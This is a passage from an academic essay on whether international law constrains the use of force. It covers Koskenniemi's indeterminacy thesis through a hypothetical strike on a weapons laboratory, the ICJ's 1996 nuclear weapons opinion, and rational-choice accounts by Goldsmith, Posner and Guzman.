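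| 5 | Descending: B's consent cannot be the test, or B could veto its neighbour's survival. The test is necessity, and A hit one building after talks had failed. | Descending: Necessity is a common standard, and A cannot be the judge of whether it has met it. Inspectors could still have visited the laboratory. |

A's opening argument can be criticized as apology, because any aggressor could make it. In round two, A criticizes B's answer as utopian. B could insist that the ban holds whatever states do, but it would then have to defend the ban as a theory of justice, so it appeals to state practice instead. By round five, both states have relied on consent and on higher norms, and both accept necessity as the test.

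A court therefore could not decide the case by preferring sovereignty to community, or the reverse. It would have to say how much danger a state must live with before it may attack. Koskenniemi would regard any answer as a political judgement about whether it is worse to strike too early or too late. In *David Kennedy and the Morals of Critique*, a tribute to Kennedy, Koskenniemi (2026) also recommends stepping back from an urgent problem to ask why people see it as a problem at all. Here a critic might ask why everyone is discussing the danger from B's laboratory and not the danger from A's air force.

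### Why clearer words would not help

Hart would place the difficulty in borderline cases of "armed attack" and "imminent". For Koskenniemi, the difficulty would remain even if A and B agreed exactly on what both expressions mean and the strike fell outside them. A could still argue that it never accepted so narrow a rule, or that a more basic norm allows an exception. Koskenniemi holds that such arguments are always available, because they concern the reasons for following the rule, not the meaning of its words.

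Some critics have mistaken Koskenniemi's thesis for one about language. Meier lists Jason Beckett's article *Behind Relative Normativity* (2001) among the works that read it this way. Koskenniemi held that international law would be indeterminate even if no expression in it were vague, so showing that most legal terms have a settled meaning does not refute him.

A better version of the objection is that both states in the laboratory case accept that the Charter binds them, so they do not need a theory of why it does. If its text is clear, they can apply it.

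Koskenniemi can answer that the two kinds of argument return as soon as anyone interprets the text. In one of his examples, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had to decide whether Iran could bring claims against American citizens. The majority held that the clear wording of the agreement ruled this out. The minority replied that Iran had joined only because the arrangement was reciprocal, so the majority's reading violated Iran's consent. Each side claimed to be respecting what the parties had agreed. The majority needed a reason to trust the wording over the evident point of the bargain, and it could not find that reason in the wording itself.

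This shows that a clear text doesn't end an argument by itself, but lawyers can still have good reasons for giving wording priority. States negotiating a treaty choose its words expecting others to hold them to those words.

### From contradictory reasons to open results

Koskenniemi's argument moves from a claim about how international law is justified to a claim about the results it produces. If nobody can give a final, consistent account of why international law binds states, each side in a dispute can object indefinitely. But their cases need not be equally good, because two incompatible theories of why law binds may still agree on what it requires.

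There are only two possible verdicts on a given use of force, lawful and unlawful. Let *C* be the set of verdicts that a lawyer can defend by ascending arguments, and *N* the set defensible by descending ones.

- If *C* = *N* = {unlawful}, the law settles the case, however badly the two theories clash.
- If *C* = {lawful} and *N* = {unlawful}, the clash matters, and the law is indeterminate unless it ranks one kind of argument above the other.
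- If *C* = *N* = {lawful, unlawful}, the law is indeterminate even if everyone agrees to use only one kind of argument.

Koskenniemi's argument depends on the last pattern holding generally, and he uses the pollution dispute to argue that it can arise with any legal concept. But one example cannot establish that it always does, and two of the real cases in his 1990 article suggest that it does not.

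In the Greenland case, the court held Norway to a declaration by its foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, who had in effect recognised Danish sovereignty. In the *Gulf of Maine* case of 1984, Canada argued that the United States had accepted a maritime boundary by not protesting against it, and pointed to a letter from an American official. The court rejected this, partly because the officials involved were of low rank. Koskenniemi complains that the judges never explained the principle behind their reading of the evidence. But both results fit the ordinary principle that a minister can commit a state and a junior official usually cannot. Theories based on consent and on fairness both support these results, the first because a foreign minister speaks for the state and the second because foreign governments may reasonably rely on a minister's word.

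A determined litigant could still reject the principle, but willingness to make an argument doesn't give it merit. Iraq's claim that a Kuwaiti government had invited its troops was a recognisable ascending argument, but there had been no such invitation. If lawyers may not invent facts, *C* did not include "lawful" in that case.

The laboratory case is more open than the Kuwait case. B's argument in round four is partly a claim about evidence, and the evidence favours B, since most states and experts reject preventive self-defence. A can answer that the record is open to interpretation, because Kirkpatrick's objection to the Osirak raid, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, might not apply to A. The ascending arguments therefore favour B without quite ruling out A's position. Round five is more evenly balanced, because the states disagree there about whether inspection would have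 worked and how much risk A had to accept. Whether inspection would have worked is a question of fact that neither kind of argument can answer. Koskenniemi's argument is most convincing on the question of risk, because the rule of necessity doesn't specify how much risk a state must tolerate.

In the laboratory case, the contradiction leaves the outcome underdetermined in Solum's broad sense, because the law excludes many justifications and gives B a better case than A. The law may still be indeterminate about some versions of the strike, such as one launched after every inspection had failed and when the weapon was a week from completion.

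### What standard should legal argument meet?

Iain Scobbie, a British international lawyer, questioned the sceptics' own claims in *Towards the Elimination of International Law*, an article in the British Year Book of International Law for 1990. Someone who shares his doubts can object that Koskenniemi wrongly holds law to the standard of mathematical proof, when lawyers try to persuade a trained audience. A contradiction would ruin a proof, but a judge can give weight to both sovereignty and community, just as a doctor can weigh a patient's wishes against the patient's health.

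Koskenniemi could reply that he never asked for proof. Perelman, whom he names as a source, studied argument as persuasion. Koskenniemi objects to the claim that legal reasoning is objective. Judges who weigh sovereignty against community rely on a view of which matters more, yet they present the result as coming from the law. In the 1990 article, he calls the growing use of equity, or case-by-case fairness, a healthy admission of what judges were already doing. He would object much less if judges openly defended the values behind their decisions.

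The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "legal". If a trained audience finds one argument better by its shared standards, Scobbie's side can call that a legal reason, while Koskenniemi would call the standards a political achievement. Both descriptions might be true, because a standard may have political origins and still rank arguments in a way that no single government can change at will.

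Meier, who set out to defend the thesis but ended up criticizing it, builds an alternative on this point. Meier thinks it is a mistake to search for a final foundation for legal meaning, because each foundation would need another beneath it. On this account, meaning comes from the daily work and beliefs of lawyers, judges, diplomats, academics and politicians, and needs no further foundation, so a rule covers a case if they agree that it does.

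Koskenniemi's 1990 article already contains a reply to Meier's account, which came three decades later. He says the problem is less why people who agree are bound than why people who disagree are bound, and how anyone should argue with them. Meier's account works well for Kuwait, where nearly everyone rejected Iraq's argument and Iraq's persistence did not matter. It offers less guidance when practitioners disagree, as they did over the quarantine of Cuba.

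### A strict grammar

Koskenniemi compares international law to a language whose grammar determines what a competent speaker can say, so he does not hold that every argument is acceptable. Kennedy made a similar point with a formula that Meier quotes, in which the same premises, *A* and *B*, may lead to *C* or to not-*C*, but never to some unrelated *D*. A state that uses force can plead self-defence, consent or Security Council authority. If it pleads that the other state's president insulted its own, it is no longer making a legal argument.

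Critical Legal Thinking quotes Koskenniemi as writing that lawyers can defend any course of action with "professionally impeccable legal arguments". If the grammar of legal argument is as strict as he says, that can be true only of actions that a lawyer can plausibly describe in one of the permitted ways. Most governments manage to supply such a description, but it commits them to further claims, such as that an attack was imminent or an invitation was valid, and those claims can be false.

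The grammar also cannot show that two opposing legal arguments are equally strong. In an ordinary language, a sentence can be grammatical and still be false. Iraq's claim of an invitation was likewise well formed but false. Two opposing pleas may be equally grammatical even though one has far better support in the treaties, the record of practice and the facts.

The grammar also has a practical effect that is easy to miss in Koskenniemi's exchange of arguments. Legal reasons are general, so every state that fears A's weapons can use A's last-chance argument too. Australia worried about this during the Cuban crisis. A can try to distinguish the next case, but it will have to persuade governments that remember its earlier position.

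Akbar Rasulov, another international legal theorist, reads *From Apology to Utopia* as a work of structuralist legal science. On this reading, Koskenniemi describes how competent international lawyers argue, much as a linguist describes how people speak, and indeterminacy is a description of the system rather than a criticism of it. The reading is well supported, since Koskenniemi himself calls the 1990 article a summary of the book's structuralism. It also separates the book from the claim that international law has no effect, because showing that a language can express opposite opinions does not show that speech changes nothing. In the preface to the 2005 reissue, Koskenniemi writes that actors can use international law to support or challenge the dominance of powerful states.

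Koskenniemi's epilogue divides the work into a descriptive project, which sets out the grammar of international legal argument, and a normative project, which turns that grammar into a critique. In the book itself, he concluded that international law is "useless as a means for justifying or criticizing international behavior", in a passage that Critical Legal Thinking quotes. The grammar alone is not enough to support so strong a conclusion, because people can use a language such as English to lie and it is still useful for telling the truth.

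Another response is to stop assuming that law matters only if its rules settle disputes. In *The Life of International Law Is Not Logic but Experience*, the philosopher David Lefkowitz treats legality as a way of exercising power in which actors treat each other as autonomous and responsible agents. On such a view, A owed B reasons and a chance to answer them before bombing it, even if the rules did not settle whether the attack was lawful. This would condemn a surprise attack more clearly than most anticipatory attacks, but it gives little help to a government that believes a warning would only let B move its weapon.

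If both sides can always build a competent argument, the grammar of legal reasoning alone does not explain why courts and foreign ministries so often reach results that lawyers can predict. Twenty years after the 1990 article, Koskenniemi wrote in a retrospective (titled *A política do direito internacional* in its Portuguese version) that he still believed in indeterminacy but had turned his attention to the structural bias of international institutions.

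## The nuclear weapons opinion and the turn from indeterminacy to bias, 1996 to 2016

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Twenty-eight states sent written statements, including every permanent member of the Security Council except China. The International Court of Justice (1996) gave a non-binding advisory opinion on 8 July 1996. The judges declined to say what the law was on the hardest part of the question, and no international court has come closer to agreeing with the indeterminacy critics.

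### Possession as a threat

The Court began with the Charter, whose rules on force mention no specific weapons and so apply to all of them. A nuclear response to an armed attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and comply with the law of armed conflict. The Court did not rule out that such a response could be proportionate, but it told states to consider the risk of escalation.

Some governments argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat under Article 2(4). In paragraphs 47 and 48 the Court answered that a threat to use force is illegal if the use itself would be illegal. A state therefore may not threaten force to take territory or to change another country's economic policy, but it may announce that it will defend itself. The judges accepted that possession can suggest a readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence fails unless the intention to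 use them is credible. But this amounts to an unlawful threat only if the use the owner has in mind would be aggressive, or would be defensive but necessarily excessive.

A state that wants to bomb a rival's weapons plant therefore has to show what the rival intends to do with the weapon, because the weapon alone does not justify the strike. Even proof of an unlawful threat may not be enough. According to Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, most scholars hold that a threat of force does not permit a state to use force in self-defense.

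### Where the Court stopped

The judges found no rule that specifically authorised the use of nuclear weapons and no comprehensive ban on it. They then turned to humanitarian law, which forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Britain argued that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a thinly populated area, might kill few civilians. Other states said that no nuclear weapon could meet the rules.

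The Court accepted neither view. It noted that no supporter of limited use had specified the circumstances that would justify it or addressed the danger of escalation. The judges thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, but they lacked the grounds to conclude that every use would be unlawful. They held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate that law, but said they could not "reach a definitive conclusion" about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

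The judges divided seven to seven on this paragraph, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. Three of the judges who voted against it thought that every use of nuclear weapons was unlawful. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, objected instead that the Court had failed to decide the central issue. Lawyers call this a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", and many legal systems forbid judges to end a case that way.

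Critics understandably took the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) as an admission that the law gave no answer. The judges had the treaties, the record of state practice and the arguments of dozens of governments, and vague wording was not the cause of their difficulty. A headnote to the opinion describes "continuing tensions" between an emerging belief that using nuclear weapons is illegal and states' strong attachment to deterrence. Koskenniemi had predicted this kind of clash between ascending arguments from practice and descending arguments from principle.

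The Court's admission is narrower than it sounds. The judges attributed it partly to "the elements of fact" at their disposal, and whether a small nuclear strike would stay small is partly a question of fact. They were also considering which weapon a state may use to defend itself, not when it may start a war. They referred to a right of self-defence "in accordance with Article 51", so the opinion doesn't help a government that attacks first because its survival might be at stake later.

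The gap also extends to threats. By the reasoning of paragraph 47, if nobody can say whether using nuclear weapons to save a state is lawful, then nobody can say whether threatening to use them only in that case is lawful either.

### Does the law ever ask a state to accept its own destruction?

One member of the majority, Carl-August Fleischhauer, wrote that international law could not demand "the self-abandonment, the suicide" of a state. Dill, a political scientist at Oxford, tests that statement against the rest of the law by examining the two ways domestic legal systems treat emergencies.

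Dill calls an attack on a private person a *subject emergency*. The law permits self-defence within fixed limits, and a court can check afterwards whether the defender kept to them. The limits apply even when obeying them means death, so nobody may kill fifty bystanders to save their own life. In a *community emergency*, an armed threat endangers many lives and the community's political, legal and cultural character. Dill's examples include Britain and France in 1940 and Ukraine since the Russian invasion. In such emergencies, domestic law tends to let the sovereign decide what survival requires, on the theory that the legal system will not outlive the community.

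Dill finds that international law only partly treats an attacked state as a private person. One might expect it to do so fully, because international law would survive the end of any single state.

| Question | Limits that the law sets | What it leaves to the defending state |
|---|---|---|
| When may force begin? | Only after an armed attack, a condition that courts have applied | Whether force is necessary, which practice almost always presumes once an attack has occurred |
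| What may it aim at? | Very little, since neither Article 51 nor the Court defines the aims | What it would mean to be free of the danger |
| How much force? | The law of armed conflict bans some methods, such as attacks on civilians, whatever the cost to the defender | Proportionality under *jus ad bellum*, which the Court affirms but seldom applies in detail |
| When must it stop? | Article 51 gives the Security Council a role | When the danger is over, unless the defender loses first |

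Because nobody reliably enforces international law, Dill argues, courts and scholars choose readings that states might follow. They know that if lawyers told a government to stop fighting halfway through a war for its survival, with no outside force coming to protect it, the government would ignore them and the law would lose authority. Dill expects that courts and scholars would read the rules more strictly if the Security Council dependably rescued victims.

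Dill accepts this leniency about the aims and the end of a war, but not about proportionality. Dill argues that international law depends on the survival of the community of states, so it shouldn't let one state save itself by means that endanger all the others. Dill proposes that lawyers weigh the expected harm of a defensive war, including harm to third countries, against the value of what the defender is trying to protect. Under that test, a nuclear exchange would be disproportionate even when a state's survival is at stake. Dill concedes that the test is not established law.

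The evidence is weaker for necessity than for the aims of a war. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the Court remarked that American conduct did not suggest that destroying the platforms was "seen as a necessary act", and Dill infers that necessity depends on the defender's own perception. But the Court was citing the United States' failure to complain to Iran about the platforms as evidence against its plea of self-defence. In *Nicaragua*, it had ruled outright that American measures were unnecessary. Proportionality has also had some force in court. Dill mentions in a note that, in a 2005 case about Uganda's war in Congo, the judges doubted that some Ugandan operations were proportionate to the raids that had provoked them. Judges seldom check necessity or proportionality, but these conditions can still make one side's argument worse than the other's.

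The first row of the table matters most for preventive force. Dill thinks a state will hardly ever be destroyed because it respected the armed-attack threshold, since a danger too slight to count as an armed attack is unlikely to be existential. An unfinished weapon could be an exception, because it might threaten a state's existence before anyone has attacked. Some people say this of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Dill also notes that the debate over anticipatory self-defence has shown that states reject limits even on starting a war if they suspect those limits endanger them. A preventive strike therefore challenges the one *jus ad bellum* limit Dill found to be firm.

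### From what the rules allow to who applies them

In the 2005 epilogue to *From Apology to Utopia*, Koskenniemi explained why legal results are predictable even if the law is indeterminate. He argued that institutions have deeply embedded preferences, which lead them to typical results even though the rules would also support others. He called this structural bias and made it the focus of *The politics of international law: 20 years later* (2009).

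Structural bias is compatible with indeterminacy. If a lawyer can argue from a rule's wording or its purpose, and can present a case as falling under the rule or its exception, somebody has to choose. People in the same institution usually have similar training, the same goals and the same superiors, so they tend to choose alike, and after some years they no longer feel that they are making a choice.

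Much of the dispute then takes place before anyone applies a rule, when officials decide what kind of problem they have. Koskenniemi calls this the politics of definition. In one of his examples, the shipping of hazardous chemicals can be treated as a matter of trade, transport, the environment or human rights, each with its own experts and usual answer. A foreign weapons laboratory can similarly be treated as a military target, a matter for inspectors or a place where civilians do research.

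Opposing sides can cite the same paragraph of the nuclear weapons opinion. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from a disarmament campaign, opens by saying that the judges ruled nuclear weapons "generally illegal". A defence ministry that relies on deterrence would more naturally begin with the case the judges left open.

The search for hidden preferences in legal doctrine is older than Koskenniemi. According to von Bernstorff's *Sisyphus was an international lawyer*, Hans Kelsen set out just after the First World War to expose the ideology behind German doctrines about the sovereign will of the state. Kelsen hoped that a science of law could be free of such ideology. Koskenniemi expects every institution to have preferences, so he asks what they are and whom they serve.

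An account that gives each institution a single bias can overstate how much bias explains. *On the road to Avila*, a response to Koskenniemi on EJIL: Talk!, points out that if he is right about indeterminacy, the special vocabularies of institutions must also be open to dispute. Officials who all want "security" may still disagree about whose security and how to get it. In 1962 the American government wanted the missiles out of Cuba, but its officials still had to choose between a blockade and an air strike.

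### One laboratory, three offices

Suppose everyone agrees on the facts about the imaginary weapons laboratory in state B, including a 40 per cent chance that B will use the weapon if A does nothing. Everyone also agrees that A may strike only if a strike is necessary. A simple model shows how three offices could still reach different answers.

Let *p* be the probability that B will attack, *M* the weight that an office gives to missing a real attack, and *F* the weight it gives to bombing a laboratory that would never have harmed anyone. If a strike would certainly work, the office will call it necessary when

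*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A's defence ministry will be blamed for an attack it fails to stop. If it treats a missed attack as nine times worse than a mistaken strike, its threshold is a 10 per cent probability of attack, and it finds the strike necessary. A's foreign ministry must also consider allies and the next state that will quote A's argument, as the State Department's lawyers did when they left Article 51 out of the case for the Cuban quarantine. If it gives the two errors equal weight, its threshold is 50 per cent and it advises waiting. A court would hear the case after the bombing, expect A to prove its plea and want evidence it could describe in a public judgment. If these requirements amount to a threshold of 75 per cent, the court would rule against A.

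The numbers are invented, and no office calculates this way. But they show that offices can disagree predictably without bad faith or a vague rule. Each office decides what the rule of necessity leaves open according to its own responsibilities.

A real court would probably stop earlier, because B has not launched or prepared an armed attack. The model matters most once lawyers have accepted that a last chance to avert an attack can count as imminence. Much then depends on who estimates *p*, which is usually the defence ministry and the intelligence services.

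### A common language for soldiers and humanitarians

In *Of War and Law* (2006), David Kennedy argued that military lawyers and humanitarian lawyers had come to share a professional vocabulary. Both groups discuss a bombing in terms of necessity, proportionality and harm to civilians. This gave humanitarians a hearing among the people who plan wars, but it also gave the planners a respectable way to explain killing, since a death that lawyers have assessed as proportionate looks like the result of a rule.

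Kennedy worried most about responsibility. A commander can say the lawyers approved a target, and the lawyers can say they only advised the commander. Both may then feel that nobody chose to kill. Kennedy wanted the people involved to recognise their decisions as their own, much as Koskenniemi wanted judges to defend their values openly.

The nuclear weapons case supports Kennedy's description, since nuclear powers and their critics argued in the same terms and reached opposite conclusions. The Court noted that no state had claimed to be free to use nuclear weapons without humanitarian limits. Britain, Russia and the United States accepted that the law of armed conflict applied. So did New Zealand, which added that this law was not confined to the weapons of an earlier time.

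That is good evidence for the availability claim, at least for the conduct of war, but it doesn't establish parity. When two sides share a vocabulary, one can also show the other that it has failed a test they both accept. The judges showed that the defenders of limited nuclear use had failed such a test, because they had never said when such use would be lawful.

### Yoo's alternative

John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, served in the US Justice Department from 2001 to 2003. In *Point of Attack* (2014), he proposed replacing the UN Charter's rule on force with one that would let a state attack, even preventively, if the benefits to the world as a whole outweighed the harms.

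Yoo argues that the Charter discourages useful wars. The Charter's rule resembles the law of self-defence between citizens, but states have no police to call, and a veto can stop the Security Council from acting against a massacre or a dangerous weapons programme. A state that does act must bear the burden of the war, while other states share the benefit, so on Yoo's account there are too few useful interventions.

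In 2016 the American legal theorist Justin Desautels-Stein compared Yoo with Koskenniemi. Both deny that the formal rule can settle when force is right, but they disagree about what should follow. Yoo would use a cost-benefit test. Such a test for war is a clear example of what Koskenniemi's 2009 essay attacks as "managerialism", the treatment of international law as a set of problems for experts to manage. Someone must still decide whose losses count and how much, and in practice that would be the government that wants to attack.

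The calculation is also less determinate than the rule it would replace. Suppose a rival's weapon could kill ten million people, and a strike that removed the danger would kill 20,000. If the chance of the weapon's use is 1 per cent, the expected deaths from waiting are 100,000 and the strike is justified, but if the chance is 0.1 per cent, they are 10,000 and it is not. Hardly any intelligence service could tell those two probabilities apart. A requirement that an attack be under way or in preparation is cruder, but other governments can often see whether it has been met.

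Yoo could answer that a crude rule also harms people, including those whom an earlier war would have saved. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but it does not support the view that present law already permits such wars. Yoo needed to propose a new test, which suggests that the old one does exclude some uses of force.

Dill and Yoo both weigh harm to third countries. Dill treats this weighing as an additional limit on a state that has already suffered an armed attack, while Yoo uses it to remove the requirement of an attack.

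### Is a predictable result a legal constraint?

Koskenniemi can consistently hold that the opposing legal arguments are balanced and that an institution's structural bias decides the outcome. The parity claim concerns legal reasons, and an institution could favour one side every time for reasons that have nothing to do with law. Lawyers might therefore predict that a court will reject A's plea even when the arguments are equal, just as they might predict the rulings of a corrupt judge.

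A better test is to swap the parties. If B had bombed A's laboratory, A's defence ministry would probably have found the strike unlawful, because its preference depends on which country it serves. A court that requires the state pleading self-defence to prove an armed attack would place the same burden on B as it had on A. That requirement may reflect a political choice to risk waiting rather than risk a mistaken war, but it is still a general rule, and it gives a lawyer who knows all the facts a reason to prefer one side's case. Part of what Koskenniemi calls bias is therefore ordinary law, and that part weakens the parity claim.

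The 1996 vote on the survival paragraph raises doubt about how predictable results are. The judges from China and Russia voted for it, and those from the United States, Britain and France voted against it. All five sat on the same court and came from countries with nuclear weapons, so an observer could not have predicted the split from either fact.

Prediction is easier for a government considering an attack. It first consults its own ministries, which have the lowest threshold for calling a strike necessary. A court, if one ever hears the case, does so years later. A frightened government will therefore usually find its own strike lawful, though it can foresee that others will disagree, as Israel could have in 1981.

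## Rational-choice scepticism about legal argument, 1999 to 2021

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Eric Posner of the University of Chicago argued that states follow international law when it suits them for other reasons, and that the law itself does not influence what they do. They began developing this theory in a 1999 article on customary law and set out the full version in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). On their theory, it would be normal for a government's lawyers to find a planned strike lawful and have no influence on whether it takes place.

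The theory uses rational choice, a method that political scientists took from economics. It treats a state as a single actor that ranks possible outcomes and does what it expects will best serve its interests, given what other states are likely to do. Goldsmith and Posner deliberately excluded a preference for obeying international law from those interests.

### Four patterns of behaviour

On their account, four patterns explain whatever regularity lawyers call compliance. A quiet border between two states can illustrate each of them.

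- *Coincidence of interest.* Neither state wants the other's land, so each stays on its own side and would do so without any rule.
- *Coordination.* Both want to avoid accidental clashes between patrols. Neither much minds whether the line follows the river or the ridge, as long as both use the same one.
- *Cooperation.* Each would gain by seizing a valley across the line, but holds back because the other would then stop holding back too.
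- *Coercion.* The stronger state decides where the line runs, and the weaker one accepts it to avoid something worse.

A lawyer could describe all four borders as examples of respect for territorial integrity, but in none of them does either state act out of obligation. This is awkward for Henkin, who defended the ban on force by pointing to wars that states had not fought, because most pairs of states have nothing to fight about. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) gives the example of Iceland and Lesotho promising not to invade each other. Both would keep the promise perfectly, but it would not have changed how either behaved.

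Cooperation needs the most explaining, because each state passes up a gain that it could take. Game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat. If the two states meet only once, neither cooperates. If they expect to go on meeting, the fear of losing future cooperation can keep them honest. Suppose that cheating brings a single gain *g* and then costs the state *l* in every later round, and that the state values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before it. It will cooperate as long as

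*g* ≤ *dl* / (1 − *d*).

If *l* is 1, a patient state that values the next round at 0.9 of the present one (*d* = 0.9) will forgo a gain of up to 9 from cheating. An impatient state, with *d* at 0.5, will cheat for any gain above 1.

Goldsmith and Posner thought that two states could cooperate in this way and that a treaty could help them, partly by spelling out what counts as cheating. They were sceptical about larger groups. They argued that punishing a cheat burdens the state that does it, so each state would rather leave it to another, and the threat of punishment then fails to deter. They also denied that customary law was an "exogenous influence on states' behavior", meaning one separate from the states' own gains and losses. Both doubts apply to the ban on force, which is both a treaty rule among nearly two hundred states and a rule of custom.

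Goldsmith and Posner's theory does not depend on the rules being vague or contradictory. Under the theory, even if the Charter explicitly barred states from bombing one another's weapons laboratories, and every lawyer in the world agreed on what this meant, a government would still compare the danger from a laboratory with the likely retaliation and act accordingly. The theory would therefore support the no-effect claim even if the availability and parity claims were both false. Posner once wrote that the lawfulness of the Obama administration's policies would always be largely "in the eyes of the beholder", but that remark concerns indeterminacy, and the theory does not depend on it.

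### Why states still talk about law

Governments employ many international lawyers, which is odd if international law does not influence them. Critics argued that purely selfish states would not bother with legal and moral arguments, since nobody would believe them. Posner and Goldsmith replied in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations* (working paper 2000, journal article 2002) that such arguments can benefit a selfish state in two ways.

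One use of cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, is coordination. Such talk is worthless when the speaker would gain by lying, but two ships' captains who want to avoid a collision have good reason to believe each other about which way they will turn. During the Cuban crisis, the announcement that the US Navy would stop only military cargo could have worked like this, since Soviet captains could learn from it which voyages risked a confrontation that neither government wanted.

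The other reason states offer justifications is to deflect suspicion, since a government that offers none may look unstable or hostile. Posner and Goldsmith argue that the vocabulary is legal because people already find talk of duties and rights useful in their own quarrels. States can borrow the same words for purposes that have nothing to do with duty.

In the 2005 book's more precise version of the argument, states differ in how cooperative they are, and others cannot tell which type they are dealing with. Legal talk takes almost no effort, so every state does it, and others learn nothing about a state's type from hearing it. Yet a state that stayed silent would reveal that it was uncooperative. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, because cooperative and uncooperative states behave alike and neither type gains by changing its behaviour alone.

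The model explains why states that use force nearly always send the Security Council a letter claiming self-defence, and why observers rarely change their minds on reading it. The availability claim only describes this pattern. The model also predicts that states are worse off if they stay silent, which makes cases of silence, such as that of the United States over Venezuela, worth studying. This prediction qualifies the no-effect claim, because it means that giving *some* legal argument matters, even though under the theory the argument's quality makes no difference.

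### When a justification carries information

This example uses invented numbers and does not come from Goldsmith and Posner's work. Half of all states are patient and half are impatient. Being fully trusted is worth 10 to a patient state, which expects many years of cooperation, and 4 to an impatient one. If other states cannot tell the two types apart, they extend half as much trust, which is worth 5 to a patient state and 2 to an impatient one. They treat a silent state as impatient, and it gains nothing.

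If a state must give up 1 unit of payoff to offer a legal justification, both patient and impatient states offer one, because both gain more than they give up. Observers then cannot tell the two types apart, which is the pooling equilibrium. If a state must give up 6 units, an impatient state would lose by offering a justification, even if everyone then trusted it completely. Only patient states offer one, so a justification now shows which type a state is, which economists call a separating equilibrium.

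| Cost of a justification | Who offers one | Net value to a patient state | Net value to an impatient state | Chance that a speaker is patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both types | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 | One half |
| 3 | All patient states and a third of impatient ones | 7.5 − 3 = 4.5 | 3 − 3 = 0 | Three quarters |
| 6 | Patient states only | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0, by staying silent | Certainty |

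(The middle row assumes that trust rises in proportion to the chance that the speaker is patient. At a cost of 3, impatient states are then indifferent between speaking and silence when exactly a third of them speak.)

Patient and impatient states all offer a legal justification until the burden of doing so reaches 2 (complete pooling), and only patient states offer one when the burden is between 4 and 10 (complete separation). A patient state's net payoff is 4 whether the burden is 1 or 6, because the heavier burden cancels the gain from extra trust. It would do best with a burden of about 4, just enough to keep impatient states out. States that mean to keep their promises therefore have a selfish reason to want legal claims to face some, but not unlimited, scrutiny.

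A government takes a greater risk when it publishes intelligence about a foreign weapons programme to support a legal argument, because it may expose its sources or be caught in a mistake. In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson showed the Security Council genuine aerial photographs of the Cuban missile sites. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons that proved to be wrong, and the United States lost credibility as a result.

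A legal plea can also harm the state that makes it by setting a precedent, since the state's enemies can later use the same plea. And once a state has committed itself to a definite claim, a court, an inspectorate or the Security Council may review that claim and find it false.

Some of these costs sort states less well than others because they arrive late, and impatient states discount them. If a precedent will eventually cost 6 but an impatient state counts this as only 3, a third of impatient states will speak after all, as in the middle row of the table. Handing over evidence before a strike is a better test than setting a precedent that may cause trouble in twenty years, but it is also the kind of disclosure an attacker least wants to make, since it might warn the target.

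### Guzman's replies

Andrew Guzman, then a law professor at Berkeley, accepted that states are rational and selfish but rejected Goldsmith and Posner's conclusions. This makes his criticism harder to dismiss than that of someone who thinks states are moral. In *The Promise of International Law*, a review of their book, Guzman (2006) points out that they sometimes present the self-interest of states as a finding, although they had assumed it at the start. Their conclusion about custom also does not follow from that assumption, because law can influence states that respond only to gains and losses by changing those gains and losses.

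Guzman argues that international law influences states through reputation. A state that keeps its legal commitments finds partners more easily and gets more in return for its promises, and a state that breaks them loses some of that advantage. The effect may be small. But Goldsmith and Posner's claim about custom was almost absolute, and it holds only if the other considerations in every decision are so one-sided that a small reputational loss never changes the outcome. Guzman calls that assumption surprising, though he admitted in 2006 that he knew of no strong data either way on the influence of custom.

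Guzman also finds an inconsistency in Goldsmith and Posner's argument. They say that states regard treaties as more serious than informal agreements, but if law were only a label, states could mark their serious promises more easily, for instance by printing them on red paper. Guzman suggests that treaties carry more weight because a customary rule says that states must keep them, so a state that breaks a treaty also shows contempt for that rule. Goldsmith and Posner could reply that states happen to have settled on treaties to mark serious promises, as they might have settled on red paper. That would explain why a treaty signals seriousness, but it would also mean that legal form had changed what other states expect, and so what a promise is worth.

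Goldsmith and Posner argue that custom and large treaties produce no cooperation. One of Guzman's three complaints about the pooling model is that they never explain why a state should then want to look cooperative. They might answer that looking cooperative helps with two-party deals, but they also say that others can learn little from a state's record in one field about its conduct in another.

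The second complaint is that legal talk isn't cheap. States spend heavily on litigation, negotiation and monitoring, and the United States worked hard, without success, for Security Council support before it invaded Iraq in 2003. This complaint is more persuasive for trade disputes than for much of the talk about force, since a letter to the Council under Article 51 can be a page long and need not contain any evidence.

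The third objection is to the assumption, which the worked example shares, that silence marks a state as uncooperative. In Michael Spence's account of education, the standard economic model of signalling, employers can learn something from a degree because good workers find it easier to get one than bad workers do. Legal talk is equally easy for every state, so states might as well judge one another by whether they attend the Olympic Games. A defender can reply that conventions are often arbitrary, and that once everyone follows one, a state that departs from it stands out. But this explains only why a government offers some legal argument, not why the Kennedy administration waited for the OAS vote before signing the quarantine order, or why it chose one legal theory over another.

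Guzman would treat legal talk as a costly signal instead. A state that says it will comply gains trust if it does and loses reputation if it doesn't. A state that expects to break the promise therefore stands to lose more by making it, so the promise can distinguish states that expect to comply from those that don't, even though the words themselves carry no penalty.

### When breaking the law costs nothing

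In Guzman's simple model of how reputations change, observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply with a rule if it loses no more than *X* by doing so, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower limit, *Y*. They revise their opinion of a state only when it surprises them.

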